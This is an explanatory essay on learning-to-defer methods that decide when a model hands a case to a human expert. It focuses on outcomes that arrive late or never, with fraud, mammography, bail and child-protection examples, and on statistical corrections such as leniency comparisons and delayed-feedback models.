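# Learning when to defer to human experts when outcomes arrive late

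## How a system learns when to defer to a human

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between a predictive model and people. For each case, the system either acts on the model's answer or defers, which means passing the case to a human expert such as a fraud analyst, a radiologist or a judge. The deferral rule determines whether the model or an expert answers each case, and which expert if there are several. Engineers could write this rule by hand, but in learning to defer an algorithm derives it from past decisions, based on who tended to be right on each kind of case.

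Judging whether the system or the human was right requires knowing the outcome, the later fact that shows whether a decision was correct. In card fraud, this may be a complaint from the cardholder; in cancer diagnosis, the course of the disease; in criminal justice, whether the person is arrested again. Outcomes can take weeks, months or years to emerge, and some never do. The standard methods for learning a deferral rule assume the outcome is already known.

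### The comparison behind the rule

In an invented example, a payments company has to decide every week whether each of 100 contested payments was fraudulent. Its model is correct on 88% of them, and a human analyst would be correct on 92%. The company learns the truth about every payment, but only 13 weeks after deciding it.

Under the deferral rule, a case should go to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the model's expected loss on an average payment is 0.12 and the analyst's is 0.08, so a review reduces the expected loss by 0.04. If a mistake costs the company $100, it should pay up to $4 for a review.

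Choosing between the model and the analyst by average accuracy loses most of the benefit of having both, though. Suppose 60 of the 100 payments are routine and 40 are unusual. The model gets 57 of the routine payments and 31 of the unusual ones right, for a total of 88. The analyst, bored by routine payments, gets 54 of those and 38 of the unusual ones right, for a total of 92. A rule that leaves the routine payments to the model and sends the unusual ones to the analyst gets 95 right and needs the analyst for only 40 payments.

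Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that comparing the model's and the expert's chances of being right on each case minimises their combined error. Let m(x) be the probability that the model's best answer to case x is right, and e(x) the probability that the expert's answer is right. The best rule defers whenever e(x) is at least m(x), and any fee for asking is added to the expert's expected error. An older approach, rejection learning, applies a constant penalty c whenever the model declines a case, so the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This ignores how accurate the expert is on that case. A payment that is hard for the model to classify may also be hard for the analyst, in which case review doesn't improve the decision.

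m(x) and e(x) are not known in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate both. Mozannar and Sontag start from a fixed dataset in which each record contains a case, its outcome and the expert's answer. They give a neural network one output for each possible answer and one for deferral, and convert the outputs into shares that add up to one. Training penalizes the network on every record for a low share on the true answer and, if the expert was right on that record, also for a low share on deferral. With enough data, training brings the deferral share to e(x) / (1 + e(x)) and the share of each answer to that answer's probability divided by 1 + e(x). Picking the largest share therefore reproduces the best rule. If the model puts the probability of fraud at 88% for a payment and the analyst is right 92% of the time on such payments, the shares are about 46% for fraud, 6% for no fraud and 48%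 for deferral, so the payment goes to the analyst.

This calculation uses the outcome both to identify the true answer and to check whether the expert agreed with it. The network therefore learns nothing about the model or the expert from a record without an outcome.

### Learning from a stream of cases

A fixed dataset already contains the outcomes and the expert's answers, but a working system handles cases one at a time, and its choices affect the data it later learns from. If the payments company acts on the model's answer, it does not find out what the analyst would have said. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played. The learner gets feedback only on the option it chose.

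Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, worked out what a learner can achieve under these conditions when the team of experts also changes. In each round, the learner receives a case and a list of available experts. The cases can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but each possible answer has a fixed probability of being correct for a given case. The learner either answers the case itself or picks an available expert. It then finds out only whether the chosen answer was right and, if it asked an expert, that expert's cost. It updates its scoring rule before the next round. An expert's accuracy may vary over time, because the description of the case can include the state of the system and the round number.

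A learner with bandit feedback has to try options that look inferior, or it may never discover that they are better. The algorithm of Dang and colleagues usually takes the option with the highest score but sometimes picks at random among all of them. The probability of a random pick shrinks over time, and in their general theorem it falls to one in ten by round 1,000. The algorithm weights each result in inverse proportion to the probability of choosing that option, so results from rarely chosen options count more and the estimates stay unbiased. At a payments company, these random picks mean that some customers receive answers the model predicts are wrong.

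Such learners are judged by their regret, which is their extra loss compared with a stated benchmark. In the invented example, suppose the benchmark is to ask the analyst every time, ignoring the fee. A learner that always follows the model makes 12 mistakes a week, compared with 8 for the benchmark. Its regret grows by 4 a week, reaching 52 after 13 weeks and 208 after a year. If a learner improves, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average regret per case shrinks towards zero. Dang and colleagues use a more demanding benchmark, the best single scoring rule in hindsight, which may send different cases to different experts.

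They prove that expected regret against that benchmark is of order T^(2/3), so eight times as many cases bring four times the total regret and half the average regret per case. The guarantee holds for linear scoring rules and requires, among other things, that one fixed rule could do as well on the training loss as a rule chosen separately for each round, which is a strong assumption for real data. Under a further condition, the rate improves to the square root of T, and four times as many cases are enough to halve the average.

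This further condition is very restrictive. In every round, the top option must have a share of at least 1 − 1/√T, which is 99% for 10,000 rounds. As in Mozannar and Sontag's method, each possible answer gets its probability, each available expert gets one minus the expected cost of asking, and these values are scaled to add up to one. The answers' probabilities already add up to one before scaling, so no expert's share can exceed one half. The condition can therefore hold only when one answer is nearly certain and every available expert scores close to zero, in which case there is no reason to defer. The example payment, with its 46% and 48%, is far from meeting it. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical low-noise regime and do not claim that it holds in their experiments, so T^(2/3) is the rate to keep in mind.

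Their main experiment used 100,000 news stories in four categories and three simulated experts, who each knew two categories and guessed on the other two. In the hardest setting, the experts' availability and areas of knowledge changed over time. The algorithm still sent stories mostly to experts who got them right, and its loss stayed stable. The stories were already labeled, so the program could grade each choice immediately.

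The theory also assumes that the algorithm receives the correctness bit in the same round as the decision and updates its scores before the next case arrives. At the payments company, another 1,300 payments would arrive before the correctness bit for the first one. Until then, the scoring rule would stay at its starting values. The proof gives no bound for that situation, though the theory of delayed feedback does provide some.

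*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, October 2026), by an overlapping group, also assumes that the outcome arrives right after the prediction on every round. It starts from the observation that an inaccurate expert can still be useful if the errors are regular, like a weather model that always forecasts too high. The learner decides whether to buy an expert's answer, fixes in advance how it will correct that answer, and then issues a final prediction. The paper also assumes that buying an answer does not affect the outcome. Predicting tomorrow's temperature fits both assumptions quite well, but a contested payment does not fit the first, because its outcome arrives 13 weeks later.

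In their setting, the outcome appears on every round, so the learner can check its own prediction even when it used an expert's answer. It can check an expert, however, only after requesting that expert's answer. The same holds in slower domains. Once its 13 weeks are up, the payments company can rerun the model on any old payment at almost no cost, so every outcome informs it about the model, but only the deferred payments inform it about the analyst. Evidence about the analyst is therefore scarcer, and the system may stop collecting it. Montreuil and colleagues point out that a learner's early losses with an expert partly reflect the learner's own corrections to the expert's answers, which it is still learning to make. If those losses lead it to stop consulting the expert, it no longer collects the data that would have reversed that decision. Their algorithm counters this with a bonus for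 experts whose corrected answers could still prove good.

### Two demands that real operations cannot meet

Well before these papers, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), a group working on fraud detection, argued in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that standard deferral methods require data that no working team has. Their running example is an online merchant whose model processes thousands of purchases a day, while analysts see perhaps 5% of them, the hardest ones.

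Leitão and colleagues first object that the standard methods need an expert's answer for every training case. Analysts hired to review 5% of purchases cannot also label the other 95%. Some methods need every expert's answer on every case, so a team of n people gets through only one nth of the cases it could cover by dividing them up. Mozannar and Sontag had suggested training a model to imitate the expert on the cases that have answers, then using it to fill in the rest. Leitão and colleagues reply that this works only if the answered cases resemble the unanswered ones, and in a running system they do not, because the analysts get the cases the model found difficult. Once a deferral rule is in use, the data it produces also lack human answers for the cases it did not defer, so they are unfit for training the next rule.

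The second objection is that the outcomes must not depend on what the experts decide. In fraud detection they do, because a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it, a problem known as selective labels. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the invented company learns the truth about all 100 payments.

Leitão and colleagues also object that training the model and the deferral rule together leaves the model useless on the cases it usually hands over, so the system has nothing to fall back on if the analysts are away for a week. Mozannar and Sontag count this specialization as a strength, because concentrating on the cases the model will keep helps when data or model capacity is limited. I find no answer to this problem in the case for joint training. Late outcomes strengthen the objection, because a company that finds out after 13 weeks that its analyst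 has become less accurate needs a model that can take over the analyst's share.

### Synthetic analysts

Leitão and several co-authors at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, later built a dataset that simulates the missing human answers. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) adds the answers of 50 invented fraud analysts to a public set of one million synthetic applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones and each marked as fraudulent or legitimate. A program generates each analyst's answer by flipping the true label with a probability that depends on the details of the application and, for many of the analysts, on the fraud model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on that score, some look at only a few details, and some wrongly reject older customers more often. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can handle in a batch, and it includes a training version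 in which each case has only one analyst's answer, as it would in a real office.

In the first results, from Alves and colleagues, the simplest of three methods worked best with a mixed team. It ranks cases by the model's score and hands the doubtful ones to analysts at random. In one typical scenario, it cut the cost of errors from 918 to 753, while the two methods that modelled each analyst cut it only to 780. They think this is probably because the training data held too few actual frauds to estimate how often each analyst misses one. Modelling individuals to plan a whole batch did help with teams of simpler, more predictable analysts.

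*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a companion method that did better. DeCCaF trains the fraud model separately, then fits one joint model of the whole team. This second model estimates the chance that a given analyst will be right about a given case, and it needs only one analyst's answer per case for training. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions within the analysts' workload limits. In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth it did not differ significantly from random assignment.

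The training data for those tests came from alerts assigned to analysts at random, which avoids the lopsided records that Leitão and colleagues complained about. A company that already defers selectively would not have such data. Alves and colleagues suggest that it keep sending each expert some randomly selected cases, to judge the experts fairly and to notice when their behaviour changes.

Synthetic analysts thus meet the first demand, at least for research; the FiFAR paper says that a system for real use would need data from real experts. They don't address the delay in outcomes. The program needs the true label to generate an analyst's mistake, so every case has its outcome from the start. The experiments are also scheduled as if outcomes were known immediately. The deferral methods train on cases from months four to six and are checked on month seven before they handle later cases. If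 outcomes took 13 weeks, a company at the end of month seven would know them only for cases up to about the end of month four. All cases from two of the three training months and from the month used for checking would still be pending, meaning decided but without an outcome.

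## Outcomes that arrive late and outcomes that never arrive

The invented payments company learned whether each payment was fraudulent exactly 13 weeks after its decision. Real outcomes arrive at varying times, if at all. A cardholder may report a stolen card the next morning, but the only evidence that a payment was honest is that nobody ever complained about it. If the company declines a payment, it never gets either kind of evidence.

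### When a case counts as settled

The delay of an outcome, which engineers also call verification latency, is the time between a decision and when its outcome becomes known. Until then the case is pending. An outcome is settled once the organisation treats it as final, either because someone recorded the relevant event, such as a fraud report, or because a waiting period ended without one.

An event can therefore settle a case early, but a case without one stays open until the waiting period ends. Suppose an analyst approved 100 payments in one week and 10 of them were fraudulent. Cardholders report 4 of the frauds within two weeks, 7 within six weeks and all 10 within 13 weeks. Six weeks after the decisions, the only settled cases are the seven reported frauds, all of which the analyst missed. If the company judges her by settled cases alone, it calculates her accuracy as 0%. If it counts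 the 93 pending payments as honest, it calculates 93%. The company sees the true figure of 90% only when the waiting period ends, unless it corrects for the reports still to come.

A settled outcome can be wrong. A cardholder who never checks his statements won't report a fraudulent payment, and after 13 weeks the company records it as honest. A longer waiting period catches more late reports, but it also keeps every honest payment pending for longer.

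### Fraud reports, biopsies and court dates

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written at Booking.com, describes how a fraud department learns which payments were fraudulent. Some labels come from the company's own investigators and others from outside, for instance when a card issuer notifies the company of a fraud. An investigator's verdict may come quickly, but it is one person's judgement and a substitute for the outcome. The issuer can't notify the company until the cardholder spots the payment and complains.

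Banks do not notify the company that a payment was honest, so the company needs a date after which it stops waiting for a dispute. The natural choice is the last day the card network's rules allow the cardholder's bank to dispute the payment. This time limit depends on the network and the type of dispute, so a company that wants a single waiting period for all its payments has to use the longest limit that applies.

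In cancer screening, the delay depends on the radiologist's answer, so her false alarms come to light long before her missed cancers. If she flags a mammogram as suspicious, the patient has further tests and possibly a biopsy, and the results show whether there is cancer. If she sees nothing suspicious, a missed cancer is discovered only when it causes symptoms or shows up on a later mammogram. Doctors call a cancer that surfaces between a clear screening and the next appointment an interval cancer.

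Researchers who study deferral in mammography have to decide how long a woman must stay free of cancer before her mammogram counts as clear. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) faced this choice when they built CoDoC, a system that learns when to use a diagnostic model's answer and when to defer to clinicians. CoDoC defers when the model's confidence score for an image falls in a range where clinicians have tended to do better. To find those ranges, it needs a record of the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the patient's true disease status for each past case. Google DeepMind (2023) says the true status comes from a biopsy or other clinical follow-up.

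The UK test set contained mammograms of 25,856 women, taken between 2012 and 2015 at two English centres that screen women every three years. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram, and 414 women did. The rest, by implication, counted as free of cancer. The window ends three months after the next scheduled screening, so it can include cancers found at that screening. But a woman with a clear mammogram in December 2015 could not be counted as cancer-free until March 2019. A long window can also be unfair to the radiologist, since some cancers found in the third year may have been invisible on the original mammogram or not yet present.

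One of the US datasets in the same study used a much shorter window. Of its 14,148 examinations, 61 counted as cancers because a biopsy within 120 days found a malignant lesion, and another 307 led to biopsies that found only benign lesions. The remaining 13,780, about 97%, must have counted as free of cancer even though the patients had no biopsy.

Statisticians call this partial verification. Only some patients get the test that establishes the truth, and the reading being evaluated helps determine which ones. Suppose 10 women out of 1,000 have cancer, and a radiologist flags 7 of them along with 50 healthy women. If only the flagged women have biopsies, the records contain 7 cancers, all of which she flagged. Her sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that she flags, appears to be 100%. Years of follow-up would reveal the other 3 cancers and lower the estimate to 70%.

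The figures in CoDoC's tests differ in the direction this predicts. In the UK data, with 39 months of follow-up, the first radiologist to read each mammogram flagged 62.7% of the cancers. In the US data, with 120 days of follow-up, radiologists flagged 96.7%, which is consistent with 29 out of about 30 cancers in the half of the data used for testing. The shorter follow-up can't explain the whole gap, because the US radiologists also flagged about 15% of the healthy women, compared with about 7% in the UK, and a radiologist who flags more women catches more cancers. The patients and working conditions also differed.

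Partial verification also distorts the comparison between the model and the expert. Suppose the model flags a real cancer that the radiologist dismissed. If the patient has no biopsy because of her reading, the records will show a false alarm by the model and a correct answer by the radiologist. A deferral rule trained on such records would defer to the radiologist more often than it should.

Dvijotham and colleagues had better data for tuberculosis than for breast cancer, because a breast screening programme can't biopsy everyone. Their tuberculosis dataset covered 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, all of whom had a chest X-ray and Xpert, a molecular test for the disease. Everyone got the test regardless of how their X-ray was read, so the outcomes didn't depend on the radiologist or the model. Xpert falls slightly short of the gold standard, a sputum culture for everyone,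 but its errors don't come from anyone's reading of the X-ray.

In criminal justice, the wait for an outcome depends on what is being predicted. Pretrial risk assessments in the US predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). The outcome is known the day a defendant misses a court date, but if he has kept every date and has no new charge, it remains unknown until the trial is over, because he could still miss the next hearing.

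After a sentence, no trial date ends the wait, so whoever compiles the statistics has to choose a follow-up period. Counting only offences that lead to a conviction adds a second wait, because the courts need time. If a study counts offences in the first year after release and allows another six months for a conviction, it can't confirm a clean record until 18 months after release, because an offence on the last day of that year can still count. Arrests would come sooner, but an arrest doesn't prove that someone offended.

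Child protection provides an example of such a fixed window. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. For investigated referrals, the outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days of the call. A placement in the first month settled the outcome immediately, but the outcome of an investigated call from late December 2014 that led to no placement stayed pending until the end of 2016.

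| Domain | Outcome | When an event settles the case | When the lack of an event settles it | Cases that never receive an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Fraud report from the cardholder's bank | When the report arrives | When the period for disputes ends | Declined payments |
| Breast screening | Cancer confirmed by biopsy | When the laboratory reports | After 39 months in CoDoC's UK data, 120 days in one US dataset | Patients without a biopsy, whom the data count as free of cancer if none appears in time |
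| Pretrial release | Missed court date or new crime | When the court or police record it | When the trial is over | Detained defendants |
| Child protection | Placement outside the home | On the day of placement | 730 days after the call | Calls that workers decide not to investigate |

### Why waiting does not help with selective labels

The problem of selective labels, which Leitão and colleagues raised for declined purchases, affects every case in the last column. However long a company waits, it won't learn whether a declined payment would have led to a fraud report, because no money left the account. A court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have skipped a hearing. If a patient has no biopsy, there is no tissue sample to settle the diagnosis, and later follow-up provides only indirect evidence.

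Waiting resolves delay but not selection, yet both leave the outcome field in a database empty. A program that changes every empty field to "no fraud" after 13 weeks is roughly right about approved payments, but for declined payments it records an outcome that doesn't exist. The company therefore has to store the decision with the outcome to distinguish a payment that produced no complaint from one that could never have produced one.

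De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a problem with training a model only on cases that have outcomes. The model is meant to estimate P(Y=1 | X), the probability of the event Y given the recorded details X, but it learns P(Y=1 | X, D=1), where D=1 means that a human made the decision that allows the outcome to appear. Suppose 50 of 200 payments to new delivery addresses are fraudulent, and analysts decline 45 of the frauds after phone calls to the customers make them suspicious. Among the 155 payments they approve, 5 are fraudulent, so the model learns a fraud rate of about 3% for new addresses instead of 25%. If the company then lets the model decide such payments without a phone call, the frauds that the analysts used to stop will go through.

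The same gap appears when the model's predictions determine who gets a label. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a lender scores applicants with a one-coefficient model, accepts those who score zero or more, and trains the next model only on the people it accepted. The training loss on those people keeps falling as the coefficient grows, so training pushes the coefficient to its maximum permitted value. Depending on how applicants behave, the resulting model can be the wrong one for the whole population even though it has the lowest loss on the data the lender sees.

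D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a student, when he advised a company that made small loans. If a human officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. But loans that the officer had refused were never made, so there was no repayment record to show whether the model would have been right to approve them. The company could therefore check whether a stricter system would be better, but not whether a more generous one would be.

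A deferral rule compares the accuracy of humans and machines. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that existing deferral methods aren't directly applicable to cases without labels, since nobody can assess how accurate either one is without them.

### The analyst with no recorded errors

In a hypothetical company, three analysts each receive a random share of the doubtful payments, of which 12 in every 100 are fraudulent. The lenient analyst approves 90 in every 100, the strict one approves 70, and the third declines them all.

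| Per 100 doubtful payments | Lenient analyst | Strict analyst | Analyst who declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Frauds approved (recorded errors) | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Honest payments declined (unrecorded errors) | 7 | 23 | 88 |
| All errors | 16 | 28 | 88 |

The company can see only the first two rows. Judged by recorded errors, the analyst who declines everything is perfect and the lenient one is the worst of the three, which is the reverse of their true order. A deferral rule that learned from recorded errors would send every doubtful payment to the analyst who declines everything, and no complaint would ever correct it. Fraud analysts are also under some pressure to decline more payments if their managers count missed frauds but cannot count lost customers.

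Leaving out the declined payments doesn't fix the calculation. The lenient analyst is then right on 81 of 90 approvals, or 90%, and the strict one on 65 of 70, or 93%. The third analyst has no record. Waiting longer wouldn't change these figures, because every fraud report has already come in.

A company could find the missing errors by approving a few doubtful payments at random, regardless of the analyst's decision. Tax and colleagues mention a control group of this kind as a source of unbiased data when automatic blocks have hidden the labels. If the company approves 100 randomly chosen payments that the third analyst wanted to decline, it learns that she was wrong about 88 of them, but it also lets 12 frauds through. A payments company may find that loss acceptable, but a court can hardly release defendants at random to check on its judges.

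### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

However, courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this variation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers. Their method doesn't require an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. It is meant to work even if judges rely on information that isn't in the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in court.

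The method, called contraction, compares decision-makers on two figures. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the decision-maker releases or approves. The failure rate is the share of the whole caseload that the decision-maker accepts and that then turns out badly. Of the three analysts, contraction starts with the lenient one, because her approvals reveal the most outcomes. Of the 90 payments she approved, the model declines the 20 it considers riskiest, leaving 70 approvals per 100 payments, the same as the strict analyst. The company knows the outcome of all 70. If 3 of them were fraudulent, the model's failure rate is 3%, compared with 5% for the strict analyst at the same acceptance rate. The comparison is fair because random assignment gave both analysts the same mix of payments.

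The lenient analyst had already removed 10 payments before the model started work, perhaps after phone calls that the model can't make, so the 3% is the combined result of the analyst and the model. Working alone, the model might have approved 4 of those 10 payments in place of 4 others. Its 70 approvals would then include 66 with known outcomes, 3 of them frauds, and 4 with unknown outcomes. The true number of frauds could be from 3 to 7, so the strict analyst, with 5, might be better or worse than the model. Contraction reliably evaluates the model alone only if the model would also decline most of what the lenient decision-maker declined.

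D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this uncertainty by combining the outcomes that two groups of decision-makers reveal. In the example, the model alone would approve 70 payments out of 100. The lenient analyst's results show that these include at least 63 honest payments and at least 3 frauds. Suppose the strict analyst's results show at least 64 honest payments and at least 1 fraud among the same kind of payments. Since both analysts received random shares of the payments, the company can take the higher figure for honest payments and for frauds, and conclude that the model would approve at least 64 honest payments and at least 3 frauds. That leaves 3 payments uncertain instead of 4, so the number of frauds must lie between 3 and 6. The company can't add up the outcomes that the two analysts reveal, because it doesn't know how often they would have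 approved the same payments. Without further assumptions about the analysts, no method can narrow the range further.

The same work gives an exact answer for two human analysts. Random assignment means that both received the same number of honest payments, even if nobody knows what that number is. The lenient analyst approved 81 honest payments and the strict one 65, so the strict one must have wrongly declined 16 more. She also missed 4 fewer frauds, so she made 12 more errors per 100 payments. The company can work this out without finding out whether any declined payment was honest. Her strictness saves money only if a missed fraud costs more than four times as much as turning away an honest customer.

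The calculation also shows that the analyst who declines everything makes 72 more errors than the lenient one. She misses 9 fewer frauds but turns away 81 more honest customers. Her own cases have no recorded outcomes, but her errors can be estimated once a colleague with a similar caseload has approved most of their cases.

### Objections to the leniency comparison

All of this depends on random assignment. Leslie, an economist at Brigham Young University, cites a New Jersey study from 1932 in which judges received convicted defendants at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%, a gap that chance differences between caseloads are unlikely to explain. Fraud teams often pass each case to a specialist instead. A deferral rule that chooses the best expert for each case also makes assignment non-random, so the experts can't be compared this way later.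 Alves and colleagues suggest continuing to send every expert some random cases, which would keep the comparison possible.

A second limit is that contraction cannot test a model more lenient than the most lenient decision-maker. In the New Jersey data, even that judge imprisoned a third of the defendants, so contraction could not have tested a model that would imprison fewer. Comparing judges also fails when they all make the same decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants under arrest for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If every judge detains these defendants, comparing judges cannot show what they would have done if released. Statistical corrections that give more weight to rare cases fail here too, because they need every kind of case to have some chance of an observed outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues would use the experts'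 unanimous verdict in place of the missing outcome, which assumes that the experts are right.

The comparison also assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or how. D'Amour calls this the central condition of the newer method. It is doubtful in court because, as Liu and colleagues note, a judge can release someone freely, attach conditions such as supervision, or set an amount of bail. Two judges with the same release rate may therefore produce different results because one orders more supervision. *Conviction Incarceration and Policy* notes that if judges differ in several kinds of decision, it is usually impossible to attribute a difference in outcomes to just one kind. The severity of the problem varies, however, and the same paper finds only small violations when it uses differences between judges to study the effects of imprisonment. In a fraud team, the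 problem would arise if a lenient analyst also phoned more customers and so stopped some frauds before they happened.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) criticises earlier uses of leniency as largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, a term from economics for something that affects a decision but is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. A randomly assigned judge qualifies if judges decide similar cases differently. This lets researchers ask exactly when the observed data are enough to determine a model's error rate.

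Many studies with instrumental variables add an assumption called monotonicity, which requires that every stricter judge would also detain anyone whom a lenient judge would detain. This fits badly with learning to defer, which is useful because experts have different strengths. An analyst who knows the travel business may approve odd hotel bookings that her more lenient colleague declines, and decline electronics orders that he approves. Contraction and the exact comparison of two analysts don't need monotonicity, so this objection applies to only some of the methods.

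*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* avoids the assumption in another way. It starts from an imaginary judge who releases almost everybody. With random assignment, the misconduct rate among the people she releases would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper estimates that average from the release and misconduct rates of real judges. In the fraud example, the lenient analyst approves 90% of cases, and 10% of those approvals are fraudulent. The strict analyst approves 70%, of which 7.1% are fraudulent. A straight line through these two points reaches 11.4% at an approval rate of 100%, which is close to the true rate of 12%. With only two analysts, though, the data can't confirm that the relationship is linear, and the estimate depends more on linearity the further the most lenient analyst is from approving everything.

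Every failure rate in these comparisons includes only settled cases. If a payment takes 13 weeks to settle, the company has to wait three months for the first full week of comparable results from two analysts who start today, even if it assigns every case at random.

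## Measuring an expert's accuracy while cases are pending

A company that can't wait 13 weeks has to judge its analysts partly on open cases. Suppose an analyst approved 1,000 payments 30 days ago, 20 of them were fraudulent, and cardholders have reported 10 of those. Both shortcuts fail here, as they did in the earlier example with 100 payments. Counting the 990 pending payments as correct gives an error rate of 1%, and looking only at payments with a report gives 100%. But if the company knows from earlier months that half of all reports arrive within 30 days, it can divide the 10 reports by 0.5 to estimate 20 frauds, which gives the true rate of 2%. All three figures leave out the payments the analyst declined, which never receive an outcome.

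The 100% is obviously wrong, but the 1% looks plausible, and it distorts every comparison between cases of different ages. An analyst who always misses 2% will appear to miss 1% on month-old payments and even less on last week's, so a chart of her accuracy will always rise towards the present. A deferral rule based on such figures would defer to an analyst who started last month over an equally good colleague whose mistakes have had time to surface.

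The same error occurs in epidemiology when deaths so far are divided by cases so far. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* explains that this makes a disease look less deadly than it is, because some cases are still unresolved. Most of the corrections that suit a deferral system come from online advertising, where the outcome is a conversion, such as a purchase after someone clicks an ad. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of conversions came within an hour and about 13% came more than two weeks after the ad.

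### Three estimates and what they cost

Let a be the age of a payment in days, and let F(a) be the share of eventual fraud reports that have arrived by age a. In the example, F(30) is 0.5. None of the three estimates includes frauds that nobody reports. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) treats such cases as having an infinite delay.

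The simplest estimate uses only payments older than the waiting period W:

error rate = reports on payments older than W / number of payments older than W

Pending cases can't bias this figure, but it measures old work. With a waiting period of 13 weeks, a figure for a full month of decisions measures how the analyst performed, on average, 15 weeks ago.

The second estimate includes younger payments and counts each one only to the extent that its report could have arrived by now:

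error rate = reports so far / sum of F(a) over all payments

This extends the example's division by 0.5 to payments of different ages, and Vernade and colleagues use it to estimate conversion rates. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* corrects early death rates in the same way and treats the result as if it came from a smaller sample. The analyst's 1,000 payments, with half their reports received, provide about as much information as 500 settled ones.

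Dividing the number of reports by the sum of F(a) gives older payments more influence. Suppose the analyst approved another 1,000 payments five days ago with a 4% error rate, and only 10% of the reports on them have arrived. The company can expect 10 reports on the older payments and 4 on the newer ones. Dividing these 14 by 500 + 100 gives 2.3%, although her average error rate over both groups is 3%. Dividing each report by its own F(a) and averaging over all 2,000 payments would give 3%, but a single report on a five-day-old payment would then count as ten frauds, making the estimate unstable.

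The company also needs an accurate F. Vernade and colleagues assume F is known, which they call an obvious limitation but consider realistic where historical data exist. If the company built F from recent reports, delays would look too short, because slow reports on recent payments haven't come in yet. In early COVID-19 data from Wuhan, correcting for this effect raised the average delay from 8.6 days to 13. Building F from settled payments avoids the problem, but F then describes how fast cardholders and banks reported at least 13 weeks ago.

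The third approach estimates the chance of fraud and the delay together. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, introduced it to decide when a missing conversion should count as a "no" and when it is too early to tell. One part of the model gives p(x), the probability that payment x is a fraud that someone will report. The other gives S(a), the probability that such a report takes longer than a days, which may also depend on x. Training looks for the parameters that make the data most likely. A payment with a report after d days contributes p(x) times the probability density of a delay of d. A payment with no report at age a contributes

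1 − p(x) + p(x) S(a)

because either no report will ever come or one is still on its way. The probability that a pending payment is a fraud awaiting its report is therefore

p(x) S(a) / (1 − p(x) + p(x) S(a))

For the analyst's payments, with p = 2% and S(30) = 0.5, the remaining fraud risk is 1.01%. Over 990 pending payments, that adds up to the 10 missing frauds. A payment that started with a 30% risk would still have a risk of about 18% after 30 days with no fraud report. Because the model produces estimates for each kind of case, it suits a deferral rule better than a single average does.

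Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit a model of this kind by alternating two steps. They calculate the probability above for every pending case, then refit both parts of the model as if those probabilities were outcomes. If the company starts from the naive 1% and keeps the delay curve fixed, its estimate rises to 1.5% after one round and 1.75% after two, and approaches 2% with further rounds.

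Chapelle assumed exponential delays, which means that an outstanding report is equally likely to arrive on any day. Yoshikawa and Imai object that real delays are often periodic and vary from case to case. An exponential curve that reaches 50% on day 30 reaches only 88% by day 91. If every report had arrived by then, the company would divide 20 by 0.88 and overestimate the error rate at 2.3%. Yoshikawa and Imai let the data determine the shape of the curve, and *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) predicts a separate probability for each day. Flexible curves need many reports, and one analyst with 20 missed frauds provides few, so a company would probably have to fit the curve to the whole team's cases. In *Display advertising* (2017), Safari, Altman and Loughin found that joint models are less biased than a model that ignores delay but require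 a lot of computation.

| Estimate for 1,000 payments, true error rate 2% | What can bias it | Standard error, in percentage points | Age of the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Frauds that surface after the waiting period | 0.44 | 13 weeks or more |
| Weighting by F, half of reports in | A wrong or outdated F | 0.63 | 30 days |
| Weighting by F, a tenth of reports in | A wrong or outdated F | 1.4 | 5 days |
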